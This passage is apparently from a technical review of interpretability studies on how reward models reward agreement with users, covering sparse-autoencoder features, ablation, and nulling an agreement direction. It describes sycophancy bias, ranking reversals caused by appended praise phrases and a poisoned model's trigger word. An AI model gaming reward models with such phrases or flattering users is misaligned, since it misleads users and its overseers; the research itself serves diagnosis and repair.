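| Shows the working | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The features put the wrong answer ahead by 0.2 points. If an engineer set the alignment of the agreement feature to zero, the right answer would lead by 2.2. But if the reward model's actual scores favour the wrong answer by 0.5 points, the other 0.3 come from $\varepsilon$. That is more than the features account for, and the dictionary can't be used to identify what produced it.

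At the last layer, the split is exact as long as it includes $w_r \cdot \varepsilon$. Leaving that term out assumes that it is small, which a good overall reconstruction does not guarantee. If the direction of the reward head carries 0.1% of the variance in the hidden states, an SAE can lose that direction completely while its unexplained variance rises by only 0.1 percentage points. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error terms from language-model circuits built from SAE dictionaries severely disrupts the model.

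At earlier layers the split is only approximate, even with the error term, because the remaining layers transform the hidden state before it reaches the reward head. The usual estimate of what feature $i$ contributes is

$$\Delta r \approx f_i\,(\nabla_h r \cdot d_i)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_h r$ measures how fast the score changes as the hidden state moves. It takes the place of $w_r$, but it varies from one answer to the next, so a feature in a middle layer has no fixed price.

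The penalty on activation can also lead an SAE to combine agreement and correctness in a single dictionary entry. Suppose agreement moves the hidden state by 1 along one axis and correctness moves it by 1 along a perpendicular axis. With one entry per axis, representing agreement with a valid claim takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activation. A third entry along the diagonal would represent it with about 1.41. The SAE therefore does better with the third entry if such agreement is common in the training text and the dictionary has room. It probably is common, since annotators often favoured agreement with valid claims in the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined.

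With the third entry added, the "agreement" entry would be active only when the user is wrong. A researcher who found it could easily mistake it for a dedicated sycophancy mechanism, even though the hidden state contains only two axes. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that, without suitable constraints and settings, SAE features may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another.

### Riggs and Brinkmann's preference model

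The first detailed study of this kind is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, by Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann (2024). They studied a reward model based on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's hh comparisons. They trained SAEs at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, each with about 32,000 features.

To find the features that most affected the score, they scored the hh answers and kept the 2,000 comparisons with the largest gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. They then used attribution patching to shortlist 300 features per SAE. This method applies the gradient estimate above to all features at once, averaging the gradient over four points for accuracy. Next, they ablated each shortlisted feature by setting its activation to zero, and reran the model to measure the actual change in score. Ablating all 32,000 features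 would have taken about 100 times as much computation. For the most influential features, Riggs read the texts that activated them, guessed what they detected and wrote short prompts to check the guess.

One feature responded to the words "I don't know" and lowered the reward, which discourages honest admissions of ignorance. In one comparison, ablating the feature raised the chosen answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the rejected answer's score, because the feature was not active there. In a test prompt, "I don't know" scored below an irrelevant joke.

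The finding closest to agreement is that an answer scored much higher if it told the user "You're right. I'm wrong." The effect held for several simple questions, such as who wrote Huckleberry Finn, where the assistant had answered correctly and had no mistake to concede. Riggs and Brinkmann traced part of the increase to three features, two for "You're right" and one for "I stand corrected". Ablating all three lowered the score, but it stayed higher than for the same answer without the concession.

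Ablation also removed other effects only in part. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Ablating the four features involved brought the score back to its original level with one wording of the answer, but left a gap with another. The model also gave lower scores to repeated text and web addresses, and the features Riggs found accounted for only some of that penalty.

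These experiments show that concessions earn reward in this model and that a few features account for some of that reward, but they don't separate agreement from correctness. A feature that detects "You're right" may respond the same way whether or not the user is right, and Riggs and Brinkmann did not compare the two cases. An answer can also endorse a user's mistake without any such phrase, for example by repeating a wrong sum.

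The SAEs performed poorly in the later layers. At layer 20 of GPT-J's 28, the SAE left a large share of the variance unexplained, and features in later layers were generally harder to interpret. Riggs suspects that the late hidden states of a reward model may not be sparse combinations of features. Poor performance in late layers is a problem for the method because an ordinary reward model's score can be split exactly into contributions from features only at the last layer.

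A commenter on the post questioned whether the SAEs were needed. Developers already read highly scored answers, notice that they are longer or contain more thanks, and test the idea by editing answers, which is how they discovered the bias towards length. Riggs replied that features help people form hypotheses and also show what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also remove its final full stop, and the features would reveal this. The post leaves a comparison with simpler methods to future work, so the objection remains unresolved. It is especially strong for agreement, since researchers already suspect that bias and can test for it by editing answers. An SAE would be worth using if it revealed how agreement and correctness combine inside the model, which edits alone can't show.

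Another commenter counted phrases in the hh training data. A web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 comparisons and only in the chosen answer in 199. The counts for "I don't know" were 230 and 165. The reward model's crude scoring of these phrases thus has a basis in its data, though a weak one for "I don't know". Riggs also said the model was poor at scoring even hh comparisons and did not expect the reward model behind ChatGPT to share its quirks.

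### SARM, a reward model with a dictionary inside

A reward model can avoid the error term if it computes its score from the features themselves. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, call their design SARM. They trained an SAE on web text at the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence, in the hope of getting features for whole statements rather than single words. They then discarded all the layers above it, froze the encoder, and trained the lower layers and a new reward head on about 80,000 comparisons. The score is

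$$r = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the head's weight for feature $i$. This split is exact by construction, because whatever the encoder leaves out can't affect the score.

GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature based on the texts that activated it. Zhang and colleagues call a feature positive if it tends to be active on answers people prefer and negative if it tends to be active on answers they reject. The paper describes ten features. The positive ones include calculations and programming, ethical considerations, and general advice, while the negative ones include offensive language and instructions for crimes. In these examples, the sign of the head weight matches the category. None of the ten concerns agreement with the user. The larger version of SARM has 65,536 features, so one for agreement may well exist among those the paper does not describe.

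The calculation features also show that a feature with a plausible label may not track correctness. Feature 57250, "numerical calculations and problem-solving", has a positive weight. The texts that activate it include two answers to what looks like the same heating problem, one giving 2,496 joules and the other 2,508. At most one of them is right. The feature seems to reward an answer for containing a calculation, so it could also reward an answer that repeats a user's wrong sum.

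Because the score is a sum, a developer can change what the model prefers by editing one weight. Multiplying $w_i$ by a constant $c$ changes an answer's score by $(c-1)w_i f_i$, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. Zhang and colleagues tried this on one feature, chosen because it was active more often on the preferred answers in a set of safety comparisons. After the edit, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose on RewardBench 2, while other scores hardly changed. This experiment did not test agreement.

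The same procedure could give misleading results when applied to agreement, as a probe does when its labels are confounded. If the user is wrong in every comparison, the feature that best separates the answers could represent agreement, correctness or just the word "actually", and editing its weight would improve the ranking in all three cases.

Building the SAE into the reward model did not make it worse. The larger version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and an earlier Skywork model at 71.8. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised encoder replaced the SAE, so the learned features contribute to the score. Newer reward models score much higher, and the best of the five that Fein and colleagues tested scores 89.4.

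### SparseRM and the random-direction baseline

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use an existing SAE to build a small reward model on top of an unmodified chat model. They count how often each feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers, then keep the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. They measure how far the hidden state lies along each of these 256 feature directions and train a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

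With Gemma-2-9B, this model ranked 93.6% of truthfulness comparisons correctly. But 256 random directions gave 90.7%, and the full hidden state gave 93.6% without an SAE. The pattern was the same on two safety datasets. Random directions do well because 256 measurements of a hidden state preserve much of the information in it. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chosen features are the ones that represent truth.

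SparseRM did have a small advantage when it filtered training data for a chat model. The chat model trained on that data scored 65.2% on TruthfulQA, compared with 64.9% when a reward model using the full hidden state did the filtering. The margins on the two safety tests were 1.2 and 0.9 points. None of these tests varies what the user believes.

### Preference instability

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies SAEs to more recent reward models, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, to study why small changes that preserve an answer's meaning can reverse a ranking. To make these changes, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most affected the score, appended phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", or inserted a trigger word that a deliberately poisoned reward model had learned to respond to. On hh, the paraphrases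 reversed 41% of Skywork-Llama-8B's correct rankings, and the appended phrases reversed 36%.

The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features at layer 12 and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of an answer. They then trained a small neural network to tell reversed pairs from unaltered ones. For paraphrases in Skywork-Llama-8B, the network was 94.6% accurate with SAE features and 50.9% accurate, about chance, with averaged hidden states. Accuracy with SAE features fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so some of the original accuracy seems to reflect GPT-4o's style.

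The comparison behind the gap between 94.6% and 50.9% favours SAEs, so the gap is weaker evidence for them than it looks. An SAE sets weak activations to zero at each token before averaging, so the effect of one unusual word can remain clear in the average. Averaging raw hidden states blurs that effect. The study's other baselines don't remove this difference in processing, and an untrained encoder with the same cut-off for weak activations would be a fairer control.

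The study also tried two repairs. SAE steering suppresses the 200 features that the changes activate most. SAE correction leaves the hidden state unchanged and adds a weighted sum of all the features to the score, with weights learned from reversed pairs. The table shows the results in per cent for Skywork-Llama-8B on hh, alongside a baseline that subtracts a single difference-in-means direction. Before any repair, the model scored 87.0 on RewardBench 2.

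| Change | Repair | Reversed pairs put right | Unaltered pairs still right | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Single direction | 8.0 | 93.2 | 87.0 |
| | SAE steering | 29.5 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| | SAE correction | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.1 |
| Added phrase | Single direction | 10.3 | 86.5 | 85.1 |
| | SAE steering | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| | SAE correction | 81.3 | 96.1 | 86.4 |

SAE correction handles added phrases well and costs little elsewhere. Paraphrases are harder, probably because they spread small changes over many features.

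SAE steering does more damage, probably because it discards the error term $\varepsilon$ by replacing the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction before suppressing any features. In the smaller Skywork-Qwen-4B, steering reduced the RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to between 57.9 and 59.8 in four different settings. The drop was almost the same in each setting even though the suppressed features differed, as one would expect if the reconstruction caused it.

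A control experiment on the poisoned model supports the same conclusion. Suppressing 200 random features corrected 34.8% of the pairs that paraphrasing had reversed, and suppressing the selected features corrected 35.4%. For pairs reversed by the trigger word, suppressing random features corrected 14.1% and suppressing the selected features corrected 95.1%. Choosing the right features clearly matters when the cause is concentrated in a few of them. If the reward for agreement is spread across many features, as the effect of paraphrases seems to be, steering a short list of them is unlikely to remove it.

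None of the three changes involves a user's opinion. One of the two datasets, whose comparisons were built from TruthfulQA, does concern truth, but its labels are doubtful. The researchers counted a generated answer as false if its wording differed too much from the reference answers. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the reference answer higher in only 28.4% of these comparisons, far below chance. Either many of the "false" answers were acceptable, or the model scored them higher for some other reason.

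### Labels, splitting and simpler methods

A language model usually names an SAE feature after reading some of the texts that activate it. These names can be imprecise. SARM's feature for "ethical considerations" activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", and its feature for offensive language activates on advice to live frugally and use aliases. The names also depend on which texts the language model reads. In early experiments with small Pythia language models tuned by reinforcement learning, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had GPT-4 describe features using film reviews. Even in the untuned model, GPT-4 described 13 of 50 features as detectors of opinions about films.

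A label that describes what activates a feature may not describe how the feature affects the model's output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe both what activates a language model's features and how the output changes when they intervene on them. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. This matters for studies that select features by searching their labels for a keyword. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), for example, selects 50 features per chat model by searching a public database for "sycophantic". Some of those features may respond to text about flattery without contributing to flattery by the model.

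A second problem is that a single concept can be split across several features. Riggs and Brinkmann found separate features for "https", "://" and the slash after ".com", all of which lowered the reward. They also found one feature that responded to repeated text and another that responded to the punctuation after it. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.14, well above the level for random directions. Agreement takes many more forms than a web address, from "You're right" to a bare repetition of the user's answer, so the reward for it could be spread over dozens of features. Editing one would leave the rest in place.

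Simpler methods often perform as well as SAEs or better. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, difference-in-means detected concepts better than SAEs. The evidence in reward models is mixed. Full hidden states matched SAE features on accuracy in SparseRM, but SAE features were much better at detecting altered answers, subject to the reservation about averaging. The main advantage of SAEs is that they can find features nobody thought to look for, which matters less for agreement and correctness because researchers can label examples of both.

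A dictionary that separates good answers from bad ones may also be responding to something trivial. In August 2026, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues tested this on mathematical reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an SAE on the hidden states that Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, produced for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.005 across all 16,384 features, but rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that best distinguished the two groups and projected them onto a map.

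Much of that separation came from whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of high-reward solutions and 69% of low-reward ones. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section had ended, and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70, though with a wide margin of error. One that used the words of the text reached 0.75 on held-out solutions. A general-purpose SAE for the same model, which had not been trained on these solutions, did not separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the 0.79 mostly reflects fitting and selecting features on the same data.

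Studies of agreement are open to the same mistake. Honest corrections tend to be longer than endorsements and to contain words such as "however", so features that separate the two may track length and wording. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of the separation these differences can explain.

### Agreement as a dictionary entry

As of late 2026, no SAE study appears to have separated agreement from correctness in a current reward model. SAFER looks for features inside reward models but focuses on safety. Other work, including *What's In My Human Feedback?* and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), trains small SAEs on the differences between the two answers in a comparison. The resulting features describe the preference data, regardless of how a reward model responds to them.

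In the closest attempt, *BiasReducer* (September 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues studied five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained an SAE-like network on the difference between the final hidden states of the two answers in each comparison, and reserved one coordinate for each of seven properties, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They tied each coordinate to its property using measurements of the text and, for most properties, answers rewritten to have more or less of that property.

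This supervision was necessary because the best-matching feature for each property in an ordinary SAE trained on the same comparisons had an average correlation of only 0.26 with that property, compared with 0.55 under supervision. Even with supervision, editing the reward head along the dictionary's own directions improved accuracy on three tests of bias by only about half a point each. Editing it along the covariance between the hidden state and the coordinate's activation improved accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

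The sycophancy coordinate covers answers that "agree with or defer to the user", whether or not they are true. It therefore tracks agreement, but the covariance direction can also include correctness. For example, suppose that on two-option questions, 80% of users are right and half the answers agree with the user. Suppose also that agreement and correctness each move the hidden state by 1 along perpendicular axes, and that the coordinate detects agreement perfectly. The covariance direction, written as (agreement, correctness), is then (1, 0.6), the same as the difference-in-means direction. If the reward head originally weights agreement at 0.8 and correctness at 1.0, removing everything along that direction leaves weights of −0.23 for agreement and 0.38 for correctness.

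| | Lead of the correct answer before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| User is right | 1.80 | 0.15 |

In a test where the user is always wrong, this edit would look like a success, even though it removed most of the model's preference for correct answers when the user is right. BiasReducer limits such damage by capping the loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons when it sets the strength of each edit. With several edits combined, average accuracy on hard mathematics comparisons rose from 40.9% to 48.0%, so the edits evidently preserved the reward for correctness there. But those comparisons test whether a reward model prefers a good answer in a plain style to a worse one in an elaborate style. They do not vary whether the user is right, so they cannot show whether the sycophancy edit also reduces the reward for correctness.

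## Interventions that add or remove an agreement direction

The most direct way to test whether a reward model depends on agreement is to remove the agreement direction from its hidden state and see which answers then score highest. Fein and colleagues did this to five reward models, in cases where the user was right and cases where the user was wrong. Nadaf added an agreement direction in two reward models and measured how much the score rose.

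### Nulling with two numbers

Nulling can be partial. At strength $s$, it subtracts $s$ times whatever lies along a unit direction $u$:

$$h' = h - s\,(h \cdot u)\,u$$

Full nulling is $s = 1$. If $h$ is the final hidden state, the new score is

$$w_r \cdot h' = w_r \cdot h - s\,(w_r \cdot u)(h \cdot u)$$

Replacing the reward head $w_r$ with $w_r - s\,(w_r \cdot u)\,u$ gives the same score as subtracting $s$ times its component along $u$ from the final hidden state. Liu and colleagues edit the reward head in BiasReducer and cap the loss of accuracy at 2 percentage points.

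Suppose the hidden state has two dimensions, the reward head is (3, 2), and agreement adds (1, 0) to the hidden state. Nulling agreement changes the head to (0, 2). The effect on correctness depends on the direction of correctness. The table gives scores before and after nulling for a correctness direction at right angles to agreement, (0, 1), and for one that overlaps with it, (0.6, 0.8).

| Answer | Correctness is (0, 1) | Correctness is (0.6, 0.8) |
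|---|---|---|
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Correct, disagrees with the user | 2 → 2 | 3.4 → 1.6 |
| Correct, agrees with the user | 5 → 2 | 6.4 → 1.6 |
| Wrong, disagrees with the user | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

When the agreement and correctness directions are at right angles, nulling the agreement direction puts the correct answer ahead of the user's mistake and leaves the reward for correctness unchanged. In the overlapping case, nulling cuts the reward for correctness from 3.4 to 1.6. A test in which every user is wrong would not reveal this loss, because the correct answer's lead over the user's mistake grows from 0.4 to 1.6. The loss shows up on questions where the user has no opinion. On these, a wrong answer that earns 2 points for its polished style loses to a plain correct one by 1.4 points before nulling and wins by 0.4 afterward.

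### Agreement nulling in five reward models

Nulling works well on some other biases in the same five models. For example, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a long correct solution to an incorrect one only 56.2% of the time, and nulling a length direction raised this to 75.5%. Its accuracy with concise correct solutions hardly changed, going from 81.2% to 81.9%.

Nulling can even reveal information that a bias had hidden. After Fein and colleagues nulled a hedging direction in Skywork-Llama-8B, the model's preference for a direct answer over the same answer with a hedge depended far more on whether it ranked the question correctly. On PlausibleQA, the model originally preferred the direct answer for 98.8% of the questions it ranked correctly and 87.2% of those it got wrong. After nulling, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%.

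The agreement direction comes from prompts in which the user suggests an option. For each prompt, one answer repeats the suggestion and the other gives a different option. The direction is the average difference between their final hidden states. Because both answers follow the same prompt, the prompt's arbitrary offset cancels. The direction can still partly reflect correctness, even if half of the users' suggestions are correct. If the other answer is chosen at random from the remaining three options, half of the agreeing answers are correct, but only a sixth of the disagreeing ones are.

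The researchers nulled this direction at full strength. The first table shows the percentage of questions on which the reward model follows a wrong suggestion, before and after nulling. It includes only questions that the model gets right without a suggestion.

| Wrong user | BigBench | PlausibleQA | MMLU | GSM8K-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7 → 64.6 | 58.4 → 57.6 | 55.3 → 56.9 | 86.9 → 78.5 |
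| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5 → 30.2 | 33.6 → 31.0 | 34.6 → 35.9 | 59.6 → 42.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5 → 16.0 | 19.5 → 15.3 | 21.9 → 19.4 | 25.2 → 22.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4 → 52.4 | 26.5 → 23.2 | 50.0 → 36.2 | 75.6 → 88.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5 → 17.7 | 11.7 → 11.0 | 23.9 → 22.3 | 51.0 → 46.9 |

The second table covers questions that the reward model gets wrong without a suggestion, and shows the percentage it gets right when given a correct suggestion.

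| Right user | BigBench | PlausibleQA | MMLU | GSM8K-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 41.2 → 34.2 | 43.9 → 27.9 | 27.8 → 29.4 | 61.1 → 24.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.9 → 26.2 | 18.6 → 14.1 | 35.5 → 37.5 | 69.1 → 24.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 57.0 → 16.8 | 36.9 → 20.7 | 45.2 → 38.2 | 35.3 → 26.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 78.0 → 19.6 | 70.1 → 27.5 | 82.6 → 37.2 | 96.3 → 27.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 35.9 → 16.0 | 27.3 → 22.7 | 43.4 → 38.3 | 50.2 → 29.0 |

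Nulling made models yield to wrong users less often in 17 of the 20 cases, but the average rate fell only from 44.0% to 38.4%. The average rate at which they benefited from right users fell much further, from 51.1% to 27.0%. On BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B went from yielding to wrong users on 36.5% of questions to 16.0%, and from benefiting from right ones on 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K-MC, nulling made AllenAI-Llama-8B yield to wrong users more often and benefit from right ones less often.

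### Yielding, guessing and other routes to the score

The figures for wrong users seem to include more than agreement. On GSM8K-MC, DeBERTa chose the correct answer 61.1% of the time when the user suggested it. A model that had no information about the answers but picked the user's option at that rate would pick each of the other three options 13.0% of the time. When the user was wrong, it would therefore miss the correct answer 87.0% of the time, which is close to the reported yielding rate of 86.9%. The match suggests that "yielding" counts every question on which the correct answer loses first place, even to an option the user did not suggest.

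Guessing among four options would give 75% in the first table and 25% in the second. After nulling, DeBERTa scores 78.5% and 24.6% on GSM8K-MC, which is close to chance. The intervention seems to have removed most of the model's tendency to follow the user on this benchmark and revealed that it was already guessing.

Guessing can't explain AllenAI-Llama-8B's 88.7%, because after nulling it ranks the correct answer first on only 11.3% of the questions it gets right without a suggestion, which is worse than chance. One possible reason is that the suggestion also affects the reward through directions that nulling didn't remove. Another is that the estimated direction included some correctness. Suppose the reward head gives 3 points for agreement and 0.5 for correctness, and the estimated direction is proportional to (1, 1/3), as in the example with half of the users right. Nulling it leaves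 0.15 points for agreement and −0.45 for correctness, so the model would penalise correct answers.

The remaining losses in the stronger models also suggest that one direction doesn't capture all of the bias. After nulling, Skywork-Llama-8B still loses 46.9% of its correct rankings on GSM8K-MC. If the suggestion affected the score only through the nulled direction, and the rankings were otherwise stable, almost none of these losses would remain. Earlier layers may have changed which answer the model represents as correct, as attention heads do in the chat models that Chen and colleagues studied. Nulling a direction in the final hidden state can't undo that, because it removes a reward for agreement without restoring lost information about the answer. Some rankings may also be so weak that any added sentence would change them.

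Fein and colleagues handled position bias by nulling several directions at once, one per option, and researchers could try the same for different ways of agreeing.

### Is agreement entangled with useful signals?

Fein and colleagues found that the intervention could not reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing helpful agreement or causing other harm. They infer that agreement is "co-linear with useful signals" inside the reward models. The loss of helpful agreement with users who are right is weak evidence for this, because it would also occur in a reward model with perfectly separate features for agreement and correctness.

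To see why, suppose the model is mistaken in the case above, where agreement is (1, 0) and correctness is (0, 1). It represents a false answer as correct and gives it 2 points, but the true answer ranks first with 3 points because the user suggested it. After nulling, the true answer scores 0 and the false one still scores 2, so the false answer ranks first. These are the same numbers as in the successful repair. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the user contradicts what it represents as correct. If it stops rewarding agreement, it will favor the answer it represents as correct over the user's, whether or not the user is right, at any angle between the two directions.

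"Useful signals" can mean the user's suggestion or the model's own information about which answer is correct. The suggestion is evidence about the answer when users are often right, and agreement may well be inseparable from this signal. In chat models, for example, Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy and useful updating from context depend on some of the same weights. To show that nulling damages the model's own information, researchers would need to find a loss on questions without a suggestion, or on questions where the model's own ranking and the user's suggestion are both correct. Neither condition in the second table can show this, because the model's own ranking is wrong on every question.

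The first table contains some evidence against severe damage. After nulling, Skywork-Qwen-8B kept 84.0% of its correct rankings on BigBench when the user was wrong, up from 63.5%. On PlausibleQA the figure rose from 80.5% to 84.7%. A model that had lost most of its information about correctness would not improve in this way. Skywork-Qwen-8B may still have lost some, as in the overlapping case, where the correct answer's lead over the user's mistake grows while the total reward for correctness shrinks.

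RewardBench 2 would be a simple check for side effects, because most of its comparisons don't depend on agreeing with a user. Fein and colleagues ran it after nulling the directions for length, position and hedging. Average accuracy was 70.1% before nulling and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. They don't report this result for an agreement direction.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a difference-in-means direction meant to capture sycophancy in chat models captured agreement in general. Steering with it reduced agreement with some true claims by 30% when the prompt was neutrally worded. An agreement direction in a reward model would likewise include agreement with users who are right, unless the examples used to find it were chosen to exclude such agreement.

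### Removing only part of the direction

Full nulling may be stronger than necessary. In the right-angled case, agreement earns 3 points and correctness 2, so the correct answer outscores a wrong user's suggestion once $s$ exceeds one third. At $s = 0.5$, agreement earns 1.5 points. The correct answer then scores higher when the model is confident and correctness earns the full 2 points, but the user's suggestion scores higher if the model is unsure and its preferred answer earns only 1 point for apparent correctness. Partial nulling could therefore preserve deference to the user where the model has little information of its own.

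Fein and colleagues varied the strength of nulling only for stated confidence. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level the reward model preferred and its accuracy. In Skywork-Llama-8B the correlation was 0.350 before nulling, 0.353 at half strength, 0.129 at full strength and about zero at 1.5 times full strength. In AllenAI-Llama-8B it rose from 0.271 to 0.332 at half strength and fell to 0.102 at full strength. In both models, full nulling removed useful information that half strength preserved. It is an open question whether agreement behaves the same way.

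An intervention that is too strong can also produce results that look like entanglement. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that subtracting a formatting direction from the hidden states at every layer cut average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5% in six reward models, and attributes this to entangled representations. But accuracy rose on the comparisons where formatting favours the worse answer and fell on the others, which would also happen if the intervention had reversed the formatting bias. A model that always preferred the plainer answer would get the first group right and many of the others wrong, even if its information about quality were intact. Similarly, a reward model that always preferred answers contradicting the user would score very well in tests where the user is wrong and very badly in tests where the user is right.

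### Adding an agreement direction

Nadaf tested six concept directions in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM by multiplying a unit vector in each direction by values from −2 to 2 and adding the result to the last token's hidden state. The slope is the change in score per unit added. The cosines with the reward head appear again here because they largely determine the slopes.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
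|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

In Skywork, the score rose in an almost perfectly straight line as more of the agreement direction was added. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But a straight line is what the reward head would produce for any direction. By default, the library works at the last layer. Ignoring the normalisation step that comes before the reward head, adding $\lambda v$ there changes the score by

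$$\Delta r = \lambda\,(w_r \cdot v) = \lambda\,\|w_r\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vector and the reward head. The slope is then the cosine times the length of the reward head, which is the same for every concept. The fourth column fits this, since the ratio varies only between 2.82 and 2.95. Normalisation rescales the hidden state according to its size, but a small addition hardly changes the size of a long vector, so the line stays nearly straight. A random direction with a cosine of 0.02 would also give a straight line, with a slope of about 0.06.

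The Skywork slopes therefore provide almost no information beyond the cosines. Like the cosines, they are similar for hedging and confidence, which again suggests that all the example pairs share some other difference. Agreement has the steepest of the six slopes in Skywork but only the fifth steepest in ArmoRM, so its rank in Skywork may not mean much.

ArmoRM's agreement slope is about 300 times smaller than Skywork's, mostly because its scores have a much smaller range. The average gap between the better and worse answers in the helpfulness comparisons is 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. One unit of agreement corresponds to about 16% of that gap in Skywork and 4% in ArmoRM. The averaged direction used for ArmoRM's cosines also only approximates how it computes a score.

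Nadaf suggests subtracting the agreement component from Skywork's reward head as a next step. This could do a lot of harm if the six directions share a common part. For example, if the helpfulness and agreement directions had a cosine of 0.7, removing agreement would cut the reward for a step towards helpfulness by 82%, because helpfulness's cosine with the reward head would effectively fall from the 0.290 in the table to 0.290 − 0.7 × 0.340 = 0.052.

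A more informative experiment would add the direction at an earlier layer and measure how much this changes the difference in reward between a correct answer and one that repeats the user's mistake. Adding it at the last layer can barely change that difference.

### Two comparisons with a flattering answer

The same library includes a behavioural test whose result seems to contradict the positive slope for agreement. The test compares an honest correction with a flattering endorsement of a false claim. Both reward models scored the flattering answers lower than the corrections. The effect sizes were −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM, where an effect size is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

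With only two pairs of answers per model, these effect sizes mostly reflect how similar the two changes were. Changes of −0.9 and −1.1 points give an effect size of −7.1, while changes of −1 and −11 points, whose average is six times as large, give −0.85. Nadaf describes the built-in examples as diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends at least 30 pairs.

Two pairs also give little evidence of how often a reward model penalises sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that agreement scored higher than correction on 30–40% of prompts. If the true rate were 35%, correction would score higher on both of two randomly chosen prompts 42% of the time.

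Nadaf reconciles the two results by proposing that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That is possible, but the flattering answers were also false. If agreement earns $\alpha$ points, correctness $\kappa$ and praise $\pi$, the test shows only that $\alpha + \pi$ was smaller than $\kappa$ on those two prompts, which could be true even if agreement and praise both earned points.

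A shared difference between the examples remains the simpler explanation for the positive slopes. In the behavioural test, Skywork also penalised confident answers and longer ones, although adding the confidence and verbosity directions raised the score. The two methods give conflicting results for all three properties they both cover.

### Contribution and effect

Nadaf also compared two ways of finding the parts of a reward model that matter. Attribution measures how much each part adds to the score directly. The final hidden state is a sum of the token embedding and the outputs $o_j$ of 64 components, one attention and one feed-forward component in each of 32 layers. Ignoring the final normalisation, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is therefore a sum of contributions:

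$$w_r \cdot (h_c - h_r) = w_r \cdot (e_c - e_r) + \sum_{j} w_r \cdot (o_{j,c} - o_{j,r})$$

where $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the embeddings of the last tokens. Patching measures what happens when a component's output changes. It replaces the component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer, recomputes everything that follows and records the change in score.

An early component might detect that an answer repeats the user's number and record this along a direction that has zero weight in the reward head. Its direct contribution is then zero, but if a later layer turns that record into 3 points of reward, patching the early component removes all 3. Conversely, removing a component with a large direct contribution may have little effect if later components compensate for it.

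Nadaf ranked the 64 components by both measures for one pair of answers in each of three categories. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

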